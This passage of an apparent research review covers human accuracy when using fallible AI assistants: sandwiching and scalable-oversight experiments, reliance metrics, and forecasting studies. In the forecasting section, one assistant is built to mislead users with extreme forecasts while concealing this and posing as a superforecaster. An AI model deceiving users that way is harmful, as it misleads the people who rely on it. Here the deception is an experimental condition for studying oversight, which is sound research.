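# Human performance with unreliable AI assistants on time-limited forecasting and judgement tasks

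## How to tell whether an assistant helped

Many people consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, while working out their own answer to a question. The models are often right, but their wrong answers can read as smoothly as their right ones, and a person in a hurry has little chance to check. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and forecasting study how well people do in this position. AI safety researchers study it too, because they want to know whether people can supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

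Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set people tasks much like this one. A reader has five minutes to choose, from four options, why the captain in a short story refuses to land the ship. The story is about 5,000 words long and would normally take fifteen to thirty minutes to read. The reader can chat with an assistant, a language model that has the story in its input but sometimes gets such questions wrong. The assistant replies that the ship is short of fuel. The reader searches the story for "fuel", finds a line that seems to fit, and picks that option with forty seconds left.

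A single correct answer doesn't show that the assistant helped, because the reader might have found the line about fuel anyway. It also doesn't show that the reader contributed anything, because copying the assistant would have earned the same mark. Only comparisons over many questions can separate these possibilities.

### Three conditions

A study needs to score unaided people, assisted people and the assistant alone on the same questions. Unaided people answer without any AI, while assisted people can use the assistant but give their own final answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which assisted people beat unaided people, from synergy, in which assisted people beat both unaided people and the assistant alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity".

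Definitions of complementarity vary. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the term whenever the final decisions are better than the AI's own. By that definition, specialists who score 90% unaided and 80% with the help of a 70% assistant would count as a success, even though the assistant lowered their score by ten points. The stricter definition avoids this by also requiring the final decisions to be better than those people make unaided.

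Most experiments don't report how well the assistant does alone, which makes the assistant look more helpful than it is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Assisted people beat unaided people by a medium-sized 0.53 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, assisted people scored 0.35 below the better of the unaided person and the AI. Those 171 may not be typical of the rest, but a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. It included only experiments with all three scores, mostly on older kinds of AI, and assisted people scored 0.64 above unaided people and 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI alone.

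In one experiment from that review, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On a bird identification task with an equally accurate AI, people improved from 81% to 90%, which is complementarity because together they did better than either did alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the same pattern as the hotel task with recent chatbots. Novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better still.

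Leaving out the unaided score causes a different error. Given only the AI's 73% and the combined 90% on the bird task, a reader might conclude only that people improved on the AI's score by 17 points, and miss that using the AI raised people's own score by just nine.

*ChatBench* (2025) tested whether one can estimate assisted accuracy on each question from unaided and AI-alone accuracy, without measuring it directly. A formula fitted to those two measures gave predictions that correlated with assisted accuracy at only 0.55 to 0.63, depending on whether people answered first by themselves or went straight to the AI. GPT-4o's lead over the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b also shrank from 25 percentage points when each model answered alone to less than ten when people used them.

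Even with all three conditions in place, data-handling errors can distort the comparison. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, and took the most common answer among the raters of each item. On one dataset, leftover data gave the unaided panels about seven answers per question, while the assisted panels had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra answers. On another dataset, their software dropped a quarter of the unaided ratings without warning because of formatting, which created most of the apparent advantage of one form of assistance.

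The assistant's own score also depends on how it is prompted. Bowman and colleagues got scores from 57% to 66% from one model on the same exam questions. A claim of complementarity should use the higher score as the assistant's baseline.

### Scoring the answers

For questions with one right answer, the score is the percentage correct. A numerical forecast is almost never exactly right, so the usual measure is the absolute error. If inflation turns out to be 3.1%, forecasts of 3.4% and 2.8% both have an absolute error of 0.3 percentage points.

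Forecasters usually give probabilities for yes-or-no events. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

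The squaring has a purpose. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast f does not affect q(1 − q), and (f − q)² is smallest when f equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If they were scored on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead, someone who believed 0.8 would get the best expected result by saying 1.

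Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Ten forecasts of 0.8 are well calibrated if eight of the events happen. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, 39% correct in the 42% bin was a gap of three points. A forecaster who says 0.5 about every event is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, even without knowing which ones are more likely. Calibration matters for people using an assistant because access to a chatbot tends to make them more confident, as it did on every task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and the extra confidence may not be justified.

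### Overreliance and underreliance

None of these scores measures how people used the assistant. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that do. Overreliance is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the person also gives, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not give. Someone who copies every answer has an overreliance of 100% and an underreliance of zero.

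Some papers use narrower definitions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts with the correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) limits reliance to cases where the person's and the AI's recommendations differ, because otherwise one can't observe a choice between them.

The narrower measures come closer to isolating the harm done by the advice itself. The broad measure also counts mistakes that people would have made anyway, and there can be many of these. In the data of Shi and colleagues, unaided panels were wrong on 63% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. On two-option questions, the broad measure would count every such mistake as overreliance, even though the panels had not consulted an assistant. A broad overreliance figure is therefore best read alongside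 the unaided error rate on the same questions. But the narrower measures require each person to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. People seldom use chatbots that way, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who commit first may then cling to their initial answer.

### The accounting identity

Let p be the assistant's accuracy. Let a be the person's accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and b the person's accuracy on those it gets wrong. Every question falls into one group or the other, so

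assisted accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about psychology. When each question has a single right answer, underreliance is exactly 1 − a. Overreliance is exactly 1 − b when there are two options, but it can be lower when there are more, because a person may reject the assistant's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Suppose p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Out of 100 questions, the assistant gets 70 right, and the person keeps 63 of those answers and changes seven to wrong ones. The person also corrects nine of the 30 that the assistant gets wrong. The person therefore gets 72 right, an accuracy of 0.72, which is two percentage points better than the assistant alone.

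The same count gives the condition for beating the assistant. The rescued answers must outnumber the spoiled ones:

(1 − p)·b > p·(1 − a).

With a and b as above, this holds only while p is below 0.75. The share of errors a person must catch rises steeply as the assistant gets more accurate. At p = 0.9, a person who spoils one in ten correct answers would have to catch more than 90% of the assistant's errors to do better than the assistant alone.

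Complementarity also requires a minimum assistant accuracy. Suppose the person would score 0.5 unaided. With a and b fixed, assisted accuracy is 0.3 + 0.6p, which drops below 0.5 when p is under one third, so the person would do better without the assistant. Complementarity is therefore possible only if the assistant's accuracy is between one third and three quarters.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. Complementarity then occurs if and only if the AI is wrong more than half the time when the final decision follows the person's answer over the AI's. They checked the theory against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then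 decided. Complementarity appeared in the three studies where the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate.

The values of a and b below follow by arithmetic from published counts and percentages.

| Case | p | a | b | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 90% | 30% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Knee MRI scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 80% | 80% | 66% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
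| Colorectal endoscopy (Campagner and colleagues) | 73% | 95% | 42% | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 65% | 84% | 21% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 63% | 89% | 22% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The radiologists reading knee scans were good at catching the AI's errors (b was 66%) but were still less accurate than the AI. They rescued 203 diagnoses and spoiled 249. Nearly all the spoiled diagnoses came from underreliance: in 238 of them, the radiologist started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it despite correct advice. The endoscopists caught a smaller share of the AI's errors but seldom discarded a correct opinion. They rescued 1,199 diagnoses and spoiled 424, finishing well ahead of the AI.

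In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, we can compare a and b between panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet and unaided panels on the same items. With Sonnet's answers, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right and fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 20.6%, on those it got wrong. Weighted by p and 1 − p, that is a gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 5.6, so the overall score barely changed. These results call for some caution because the researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to conditions at random, and p here is the model's accuracy when answering separately, not the accuracy of the advice that people saw.

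The identity applies only when answers are either right or wrong. If a person thinks an event has a 40% chance and the assistant gives 80%, the person may settle on 60%, which neither adopts nor rejects the advice. Complementarity still makes sense for such forecasts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by the size of errors, so it means that assisted people have a lower average Brier score, or a lower absolute error, than both unaided people and the assistant alone.

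### Why a and b do not stay put

The break-even points above hold a and b fixed while p changes, but people react to the assistant's quality. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly came to rely too much on accurate automation and too little on unreliable automation. If so, a very poor assistant may do less harm than the formula predicts, because people stop listening to it, and they may hardly check a very good one for its rare errors. This is one reason to test people with a deliberately bad assistant, as a 2023 forecasting experiment did.

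Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In the work of Shi and colleagues, unaided panels got about 76% right where Sonnet was right and 37% where it was wrong. A harder set of questions will usually lower p, a and b together. It may also increase overreliance, which several earlier studies cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) link to harder tasks.

That survey of earlier work also lists time pressure among the influences on reliance, probably because checking an answer takes time, while accepting it takes almost none. A tight limit should therefore push a up and b down. If a rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and b fell from 0.30 to 0.13, with p at 0.7, assisted accuracy would stay at about 0.72. A study that reported only the percentage correct would show no effect of the time limit, even though people caught fewer than half as many of the assistant's errors.

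The way an assistant presents its answer also affects whether people rely on it too much or too little, and reducing one error often increases the other. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that argued as a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, while one that simply recommended an answer reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. More informative confidence ratings can avoid this trade-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people working with the AI did better than either they or the AI did alone. Feedback on whether their answers were right may help people in a similar way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed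 the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that AI explanations were associated with better combined results when people also received feedback on outcomes, and with worse results when they did not.

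## Exam and five-minute reading questions with a fallible assistant

The story about the captain who won't land comes from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which Bowman and colleagues published in November 2022. Its assistant was much weaker than today's chatbots. The experiment still matters because its design has shaped later work and because, unlike in most later studies, assisted people clearly beat both unaided people and the assistant alone.

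### Sandwiching

The design comes from a proposal in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, so it could probably give better advice than strangers on the internet. But it had learned to continue text plausibly, which often meant imitating those strangers. Cotra wanted researchers to practise getting a model's best answers when they could not judge the answers themselves, because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than any expert.

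Somebody has to be able to mark the answers, or nobody will learn whether the practice worked. Sandwiching makes this possible by using a task on which the model is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts mark the results. In the health example, people with no medical training would prompt or retrain the model until they believed its advice, and doctors would then check it. If a method passed this test on many tasks, researchers would have some reason to trust it where no expert can check.

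One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that this would be easy, saying it was much like a business owner who knows no law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that after centuries of practice, such pairs still tend to do worse than an owner who knows the law.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, whereas the full version also lets them retrain it or inspect its workings, and an answer key replaced the experts. Both changes made the experiment far simpler to run, and it seemed sensible to test whether conversation alone helped before building anything more elaborate. The result is narrower, though, because multiple-choice questions have one clear answer, unlike most requests for advice, and an answer key can't show how well the model would have done under expert supervision.

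### The two tasks and the assistant

The exam questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of them require specialist knowledge, and participants had no time limit. The reading questions, about long stories and articles, came from QuALITY, which researchers have also used to test debate as a method of supervision. Any educated reader can answer these questions after reading the text carefully, so Bowman and colleagues made them hard by allowing only five minutes. Another comment on Cotra's post had suggested turning capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time. When the timer ran out, the software submitted whichever option the participant had selected.

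The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic had used people's ratings of its replies to train it to be helpful. The software did not give the assistant the question on either task, so participants had to decide what to ask it.

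A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's input but left it on the participant's screen. Participants read in the instructions that resetting could help because the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so one mistake often distorted its later replies. They also read that simply asking for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, and were encouraged to aim for 80% or 90%.

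Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues included this feedback so that participants could discover which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising an AI on questions that nobody can answer would not have this feedback.

### The results

The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the calibration error in percentage points.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
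|---|---|---|
| Unaided, average person | 57.2% (6) | 48.6% (17) |
| Unaided, vote of four people | 66.0% (10) | 50.0% (15) |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% (6) | 59.2% (7) |
| Assistant alone, best prompting | 65.6% (16) | 66.9% (17) |
| Assisted, average person | 75.4% (12) | 76.8% (7) |
| Assisted, vote of four people | 78.0% (18) | 86.0% (11) |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

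With the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and the researchers kept the version that a separate scoring model rated highest. On MMLU, they also gave the model five answered questions first.

The average assisted person beat this stronger baseline by about ten points on both tasks, and the average unaided person by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, which is complementarity in the strict sense. By the accounting identity, even people who were right whenever the assistant was right would have needed to answer correctly 28% of the questions it got wrong on MMLU, and 30% on QuALITY, to score this well.

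With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the MMLU exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the QuALITY reading questions. Calibration improved on QuALITY, where unaided readers were underconfident (38% confidence, 49% accuracy) and assisted readers' confidence nearly matched their accuracy. On MMLU, people went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. This is probably because readers could check the assistant's claims against the story, while people answering exam questions had nothing to check them against.

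### The confidence-weighted vote

The vote combines four people's answers to the same question. Bowman and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. Each person chooses one of the four options and one of five confidence levels, from 25% to "certain".
2. The chosen option gets that confidence as its probability, and the other three options share the remainder equally. "Certain" counts as 99%, so that no option ever gets a probability of zero.
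3. For each option, the four people's probabilities are multiplied together. The option with the largest product wins.

Suppose three people choose B with 60% confidence and the fourth is certain of C. The first three each give C a probability of 0.133, and the fourth gives B a probability of 0.0033.

B: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.0033 ≈ 0.0007

C: 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0023

C wins, although three of the four people chose B. If those three had been 80% confident, B would have won by 0.0017 to 0.0003. A person who reports 25% gives every option the same probability and so has no effect on the result.

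The rule works well when the most confident people know the answer. It added nine points for unaided people on MMLU, probably because different people know different subjects, but only one point on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the story. With the assistant, it added nine points on QuALITY but less than three on MMLU, perhaps because people who had all questioned the same assistant picked up the same errors.

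Multiplying also makes the vote's confidence very high. It reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY therefore carried maximum confidence, so a supervisor who reviewed only the lower-confidence answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

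### How participants checked the assistant

In several pages of notes about what worked, participants reported that on the exam questions they came to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many found it best to ask for definitions and background before asking for an answer, and one remarked that this avoided being primed with a false answer. In one published conversation about a restriction in a property deed, the participant asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment and an easement. The participant then reset the chat and pasted in the full question with all four options. The assistant correctly chose the negative covenant, which fitted the definitions it had given earlier.

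Some participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and pressed reset between questions. If the assistant answered "true" for two options, or for none, its answers showed that it was uncertain. Others asked it to show every step of a calculation so they could find the faulty one.

On the reading questions, participants preferred to ask for a quotation and then search the story for it. When the assistant only paraphrased, they searched for any distinctive term it used, such as "radium gun". They could also notice when the assistant's evidence didn't support its answer. One participant asked whether a space patrolman in the story was ever mugged. The assistant said he was, but then described a space battle. The participant rejected the option that mentioned a mugging and chose the correct one.

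The time limit seems to have discouraged the slower checks. Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets on MMLU, but 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY, where participants also seldom asked separate true-or-false questions. Quotations were still practical because they take one request and one search. But only the reading task was timed, so the timer may not explain the whole difference. Participants also had less need to question the assistant on QuALITY because they had the story on screen.

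Cross-examination can also fail. One participant had to say which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the assistant denied that it was the laissez-faire style and denied that it was the authoritarian style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Resetting exposes an error only if the assistant gives different answers on different attempts, and here its replies showed no sign of doubt about the authoritarian style.

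Even when an assistant answers inconsistently, the person using it may not know better. Shi and colleagues studied questions where Sonnet gave the same answer at most three times out of five. Among these questions, on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, only the people were right on 33 and only Sonnet on 17. On a set of safety questions, only Sonnet was right on 17 and only the people on 11.

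### Did the checking produce the gains?

Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies helped people do so well. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the conversations in *Confirmation bias*, they found that MMLU conversations ending in a correct answer had fewer human turns than those ending in a wrong one, averaging 4.5 against 5.6. People who used the reset button were also less likely to be right. The difference in turns was larger in an unpublished replication dataset from Bowman's team, at 3.6 against 5.8.

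Recchia and colleagues think many participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. That strategy would score higher than both unaided people and the assistant alone, even if participants never detected an error by the assistant.

By a rough calculation, people using that strategy would score about 76% on MMLU, almost exactly what assisted people scored. Unaided people scored 57.2%. If they know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. If they accept the assistant's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it gets 57.2% of those right, as it did when asked directly, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 0.76.

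This probably overrates the simple strategy, because the questions people can't answer tend to be harder for the model too. The number of turns isn't decisive evidence either, since hard questions prompt longer conversations whatever the strategy. But the exam result doesn't show that ordinary people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

The reading result is better evidence that people checked the assistant's claims. The same calculation gives 72% on QuALITY, about five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of turns and accuracy on that task. Readers could check the assistant's claims against a text.

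### Weaknesses of the experiment

The results come from four people per task. In each group of five, one person scored far higher than the others when working without the assistant (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because they also outscored the model, so its performance did not fall between theirs and the experts'.

Excluding the two strong performers makes the assistant's benefit to people look larger. Including them would have raised unaided accuracy to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, five and eight points above the published figures. Their exclusion is less likely to have inflated the lead of people using the assistant over the assistant alone, because these two would probably have done well with the assistant too.

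The number of questions is also small. A score of 75% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way if the four people tended to miss the same questions, and about four if their errors were unrelated. The ten-point lead over the assistant is larger than either margin, but only slightly larger than the eight-point one. Assisted people, unaided people and the model also answered different samples of questions, and some samples may have been easier.

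Showing participants the correct answers seems to have had little effect on the results. Accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Because everyone did the assisted questions first, anything they learned would have helped them more on the unaided questions, making the assistant look less useful.

Participants earned at least $20 an hour but nothing extra for correct answers. Later studies suggest that a small bonus would have changed little. In pilots for *ChatBench*, accuracy was about three points higher with a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies, which had no significant effect on accuracy.

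### Newer models and later versions of the design

MMLU no longer works for sandwiching, because models have reached the estimated expert score of 90%. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% in February 2026, and by June LLM Stats listed a cheap open-weight model at 90.0%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has also become too easy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from its main index after Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Comparable recent scores on QuALITY are hard to find, so it is less clear how much room models have left to improve on that benchmark.

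The closest repeat of the exam task used an older model. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people consult OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers chose these subjects because participants were unlikely to know them. They also gave participants the checking strategies from the 2022 experiment. People scored 55% unaided and 71% with the assistant, but the assistant alone scored 75%.

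Each of the 192 people saw one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, people answered incorrectly. The 72 correct answers also overstate how well people detected errors, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning the model. Some people can find errors this way, but in this experiment too few did to make up for the correct answers that people rejected.

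*ChatBench* used MMLU again on a much larger scale, with 650 participants, 396 questions and two models from 2024. The table shows results for participants who used the assistant from the start, as in the 2022 experiment.

| Subject | GPT-4o: unaided / assisted / alone | Llama-3.1-8b: unaided / assisted / alone |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% / 92% / 99% | 81% / 86% / 88% |
| High school maths | 41% / 70% / 85% | 45% / 62% / 64% |
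| College maths | 28% / 52% / 73% | 40% / 46% / 41% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% / 84% / 97% | 46% / 67% / 62% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% / 79% / 72% | 79% / 72% / 49% |

People assisted by GPT-4o scored well below the model alone in maths and physics. They outscored both the model alone and unassisted people only on moral scenarios, by a margin that could be due to chance. People assisted by the weaker Llama model roughly matched it in maths and physics. On moral scenarios they did far better than Llama alone, but no better than unassisted people.

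People often went wrong when asking the assistant for help, before they had an answer to judge. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but the person got wrong. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Many people had asked a different or incomplete question, for example by leaving out a number. The interface blocked copying and pasting, which made these mistakes more likely than in the 2022 experiment, where participants could paste the whole question.

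*ChatBench* also shows how easily a weak baseline can create apparent complementarity. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, it scored about 50% on high school maths, far below the 70% that assisted people scored. When it could reason in ordinary text, it scored 85%. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by letting their model reason before it answered.

People still seem able to improve on an assistant's accuracy when they have a document to consult. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants answered questions about documents with an assistant that retrieved relevant passages. They were more accurate than the assistant alone with every model tested, though some of the models had as few as three billion parameters. The gains can disappear with stronger models and harder questions. On two of the datasets in Shi and colleagues, the best ways of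 combining unaided people's answers with those of Sonnet or Google's Gemini scored within one point of the model alone.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to a task without an answer key. Non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements. They have an idea of what they want but can't describe it fully or reliably check the result. The study measures how closely the document matches what they intended. This is closer to Cotra's health example than a multiple-choice exam is, because the person has to work out what to ask for as well as whether to believe the reply.

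## Forecasting with a good and a deliberately bad assistant

Neither people nor models can have memorised the answers to forecasting questions, because the events haven't happened yet. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, used such questions to test how much the quality of an assistant's advice matters. On 21 November 2023, they had 991 people forecast six numbers that would become known around the end of December. Some people used an assistant told to forecast well, and others used one told to forecast badly. Both groups made smaller errors on average than a control group whose chatbot gave no forecasts. The final version of the paper, published in a journal in 2025, has the same main results.

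### The assistants and the control group

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They forecast:

- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, a US share index, on 29 December
- the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean during December
- Bitcoin's hash rate on 31 December, which is the number of calculations per second made by the computers that run the Bitcoin network
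- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December
- the number of AI papers posted on a large preprint site during December
- the price of a US dollar in Russian roubles on 30 December

Participants could type in any number. Each person earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100. Drawing winners from the top ten reduced the temptation to gamble on an extreme forecast, which is stronger when only the very best forecasters win.

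Both assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The model had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it had no information about the previous seven months. The good assistant was instructed to act as a superforecaster, someone with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It was also told to start from the outcomes of similar cases, adjust for current circumstances, give arguments on both sides and offer a best estimate with a range.

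The bad assistant had instructions to ignore base rates (how similar cases usually turn out), take an extreme position far from any historical trend and admit no uncertainty. It also had to hide this and convince people that it was a superforecaster with a good record. It is therefore a harsher test than an ordinary unreliable chatbot, which isn't meant to mislead anyone.

The control group chatted with DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model instructed not to give forecasts. Everyone in the study had to send their chatbot at least one message. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot because people without one might have rushed through the questions, which would have made the assistants look more useful than they were.

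The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either assistant made people more accurate than they would have been without AI. The first version of *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) nevertheless stated that human involvement had raised poor model forecasts well above what people could have achieved alone. The revised version omits this claim and lists the missing comparison as a limitation, although the researchers think it unlikely that the assistants did harm overall.

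Schoenegger and colleagues describe no time limit. The only cap was 25 messages per person, which they didn't tell participants about. Participants may have hurried anyway because they were paid a flat fee, but nothing stopped them from checking a number, whereas readers in the 2022 experiment had only five minutes per question.

### Measuring the errors

A miss of 500 flights can't be compared directly with a miss of five roubles. The researchers put the six questions on one scale as follows:

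1. They took the absolute difference between each forecast and the true value.
2. They trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. The paper describes this as removing values, but a later analysis uses 5,946 forecasts, which is all 991 people times six questions. They must therefore have replaced the extreme errors with less extreme ones.
3. They divided each error by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the control group's errors on that question.
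4. They trimmed again at three standard deviations.

If the control group's errors on the exchange rate have a standard deviation of ten roubles, a forecast of 105 roubles when the true rate is 90 is off by 15 roubles, which counts as an error of 1.5. Each person's score is the average of their six errors, and lower is better.

The researchers also asked each assistant for its own forecasts. The table shows how far these were from the truth, followed by the average error of the people in each group.

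| Question | Good assistant alone | Bad assistant alone | Control group | People with good assistant | People with bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrant arrivals | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
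| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%. Both improvements are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.04 between the two assistants could be (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.11). Still, the researchers had predicted that people with the good assistant would do better, and its own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions.

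### How one question reversed the ranking

Without the hash-rate question, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the bad one. The good assistant now reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference.

The hash rate question caused the reversal. On that question, people with the bad assistant had an average error 0.63 lower than people with the good one, which gave them an advantage of about 0.10 when averaged over all six questions. Their average errors on the other five questions were higher by a total of 0.38, or about 0.06 when averaged over six.

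Many people in the control group and the good assistant's group gave hash rates that were far too low. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars. People with the bad assistant were less than half as likely to enter a number that could have been the price, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher. The bad assistant tended to give high numbers, which happened to help on a question where most people guessed far too low.

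The published medians suggest that the mistake was common. By subtraction, the median error on this question was about 2.6 in both the control group and the good assistant's group, but about 1.1 in the bad assistant's group. These first two groups would have almost the same large median error if more than half the people in each had entered numbers that were tiny compared with the answer. If the answer is 500 million, for example, forecasts of 40,000 and 400,000 both miss by almost 500 million.

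If this is right, copying the good assistant's forecast, which was 49% too low, would have given an error of about 1.3, half its typical user's error. That forecast was therefore not the main reason its users did badly. Perhaps many of them never asked it for the hash rate, or entered its answer in the wrong unit.

There is a good case for excluding the question, since mistaking a hash rate for a price is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts. But the researchers chose to exclude it after seeing the results, and they call for further tests of that choice. On two of the other five questions, the share index and flights, people with the bad assistant did better than people with the good one. The statistical tests account for chance differences between people but not for the choice of questions, and five different questions could have produced a different ranking. The advantage of both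 assistant groups over the control group is more secure, because each did better on five of the six questions.

### Better individuals and a worse group median

Forecasting organisations often combine people's forecasts by taking the median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order. Schoenegger and colleagues expected assistants to make this combined forecast worse, because people who consult the same assistant may make the same mistakes. They averaged the medians for the questions in each group.

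| Measure | Control group | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person's error, without hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median's error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median's error, without hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

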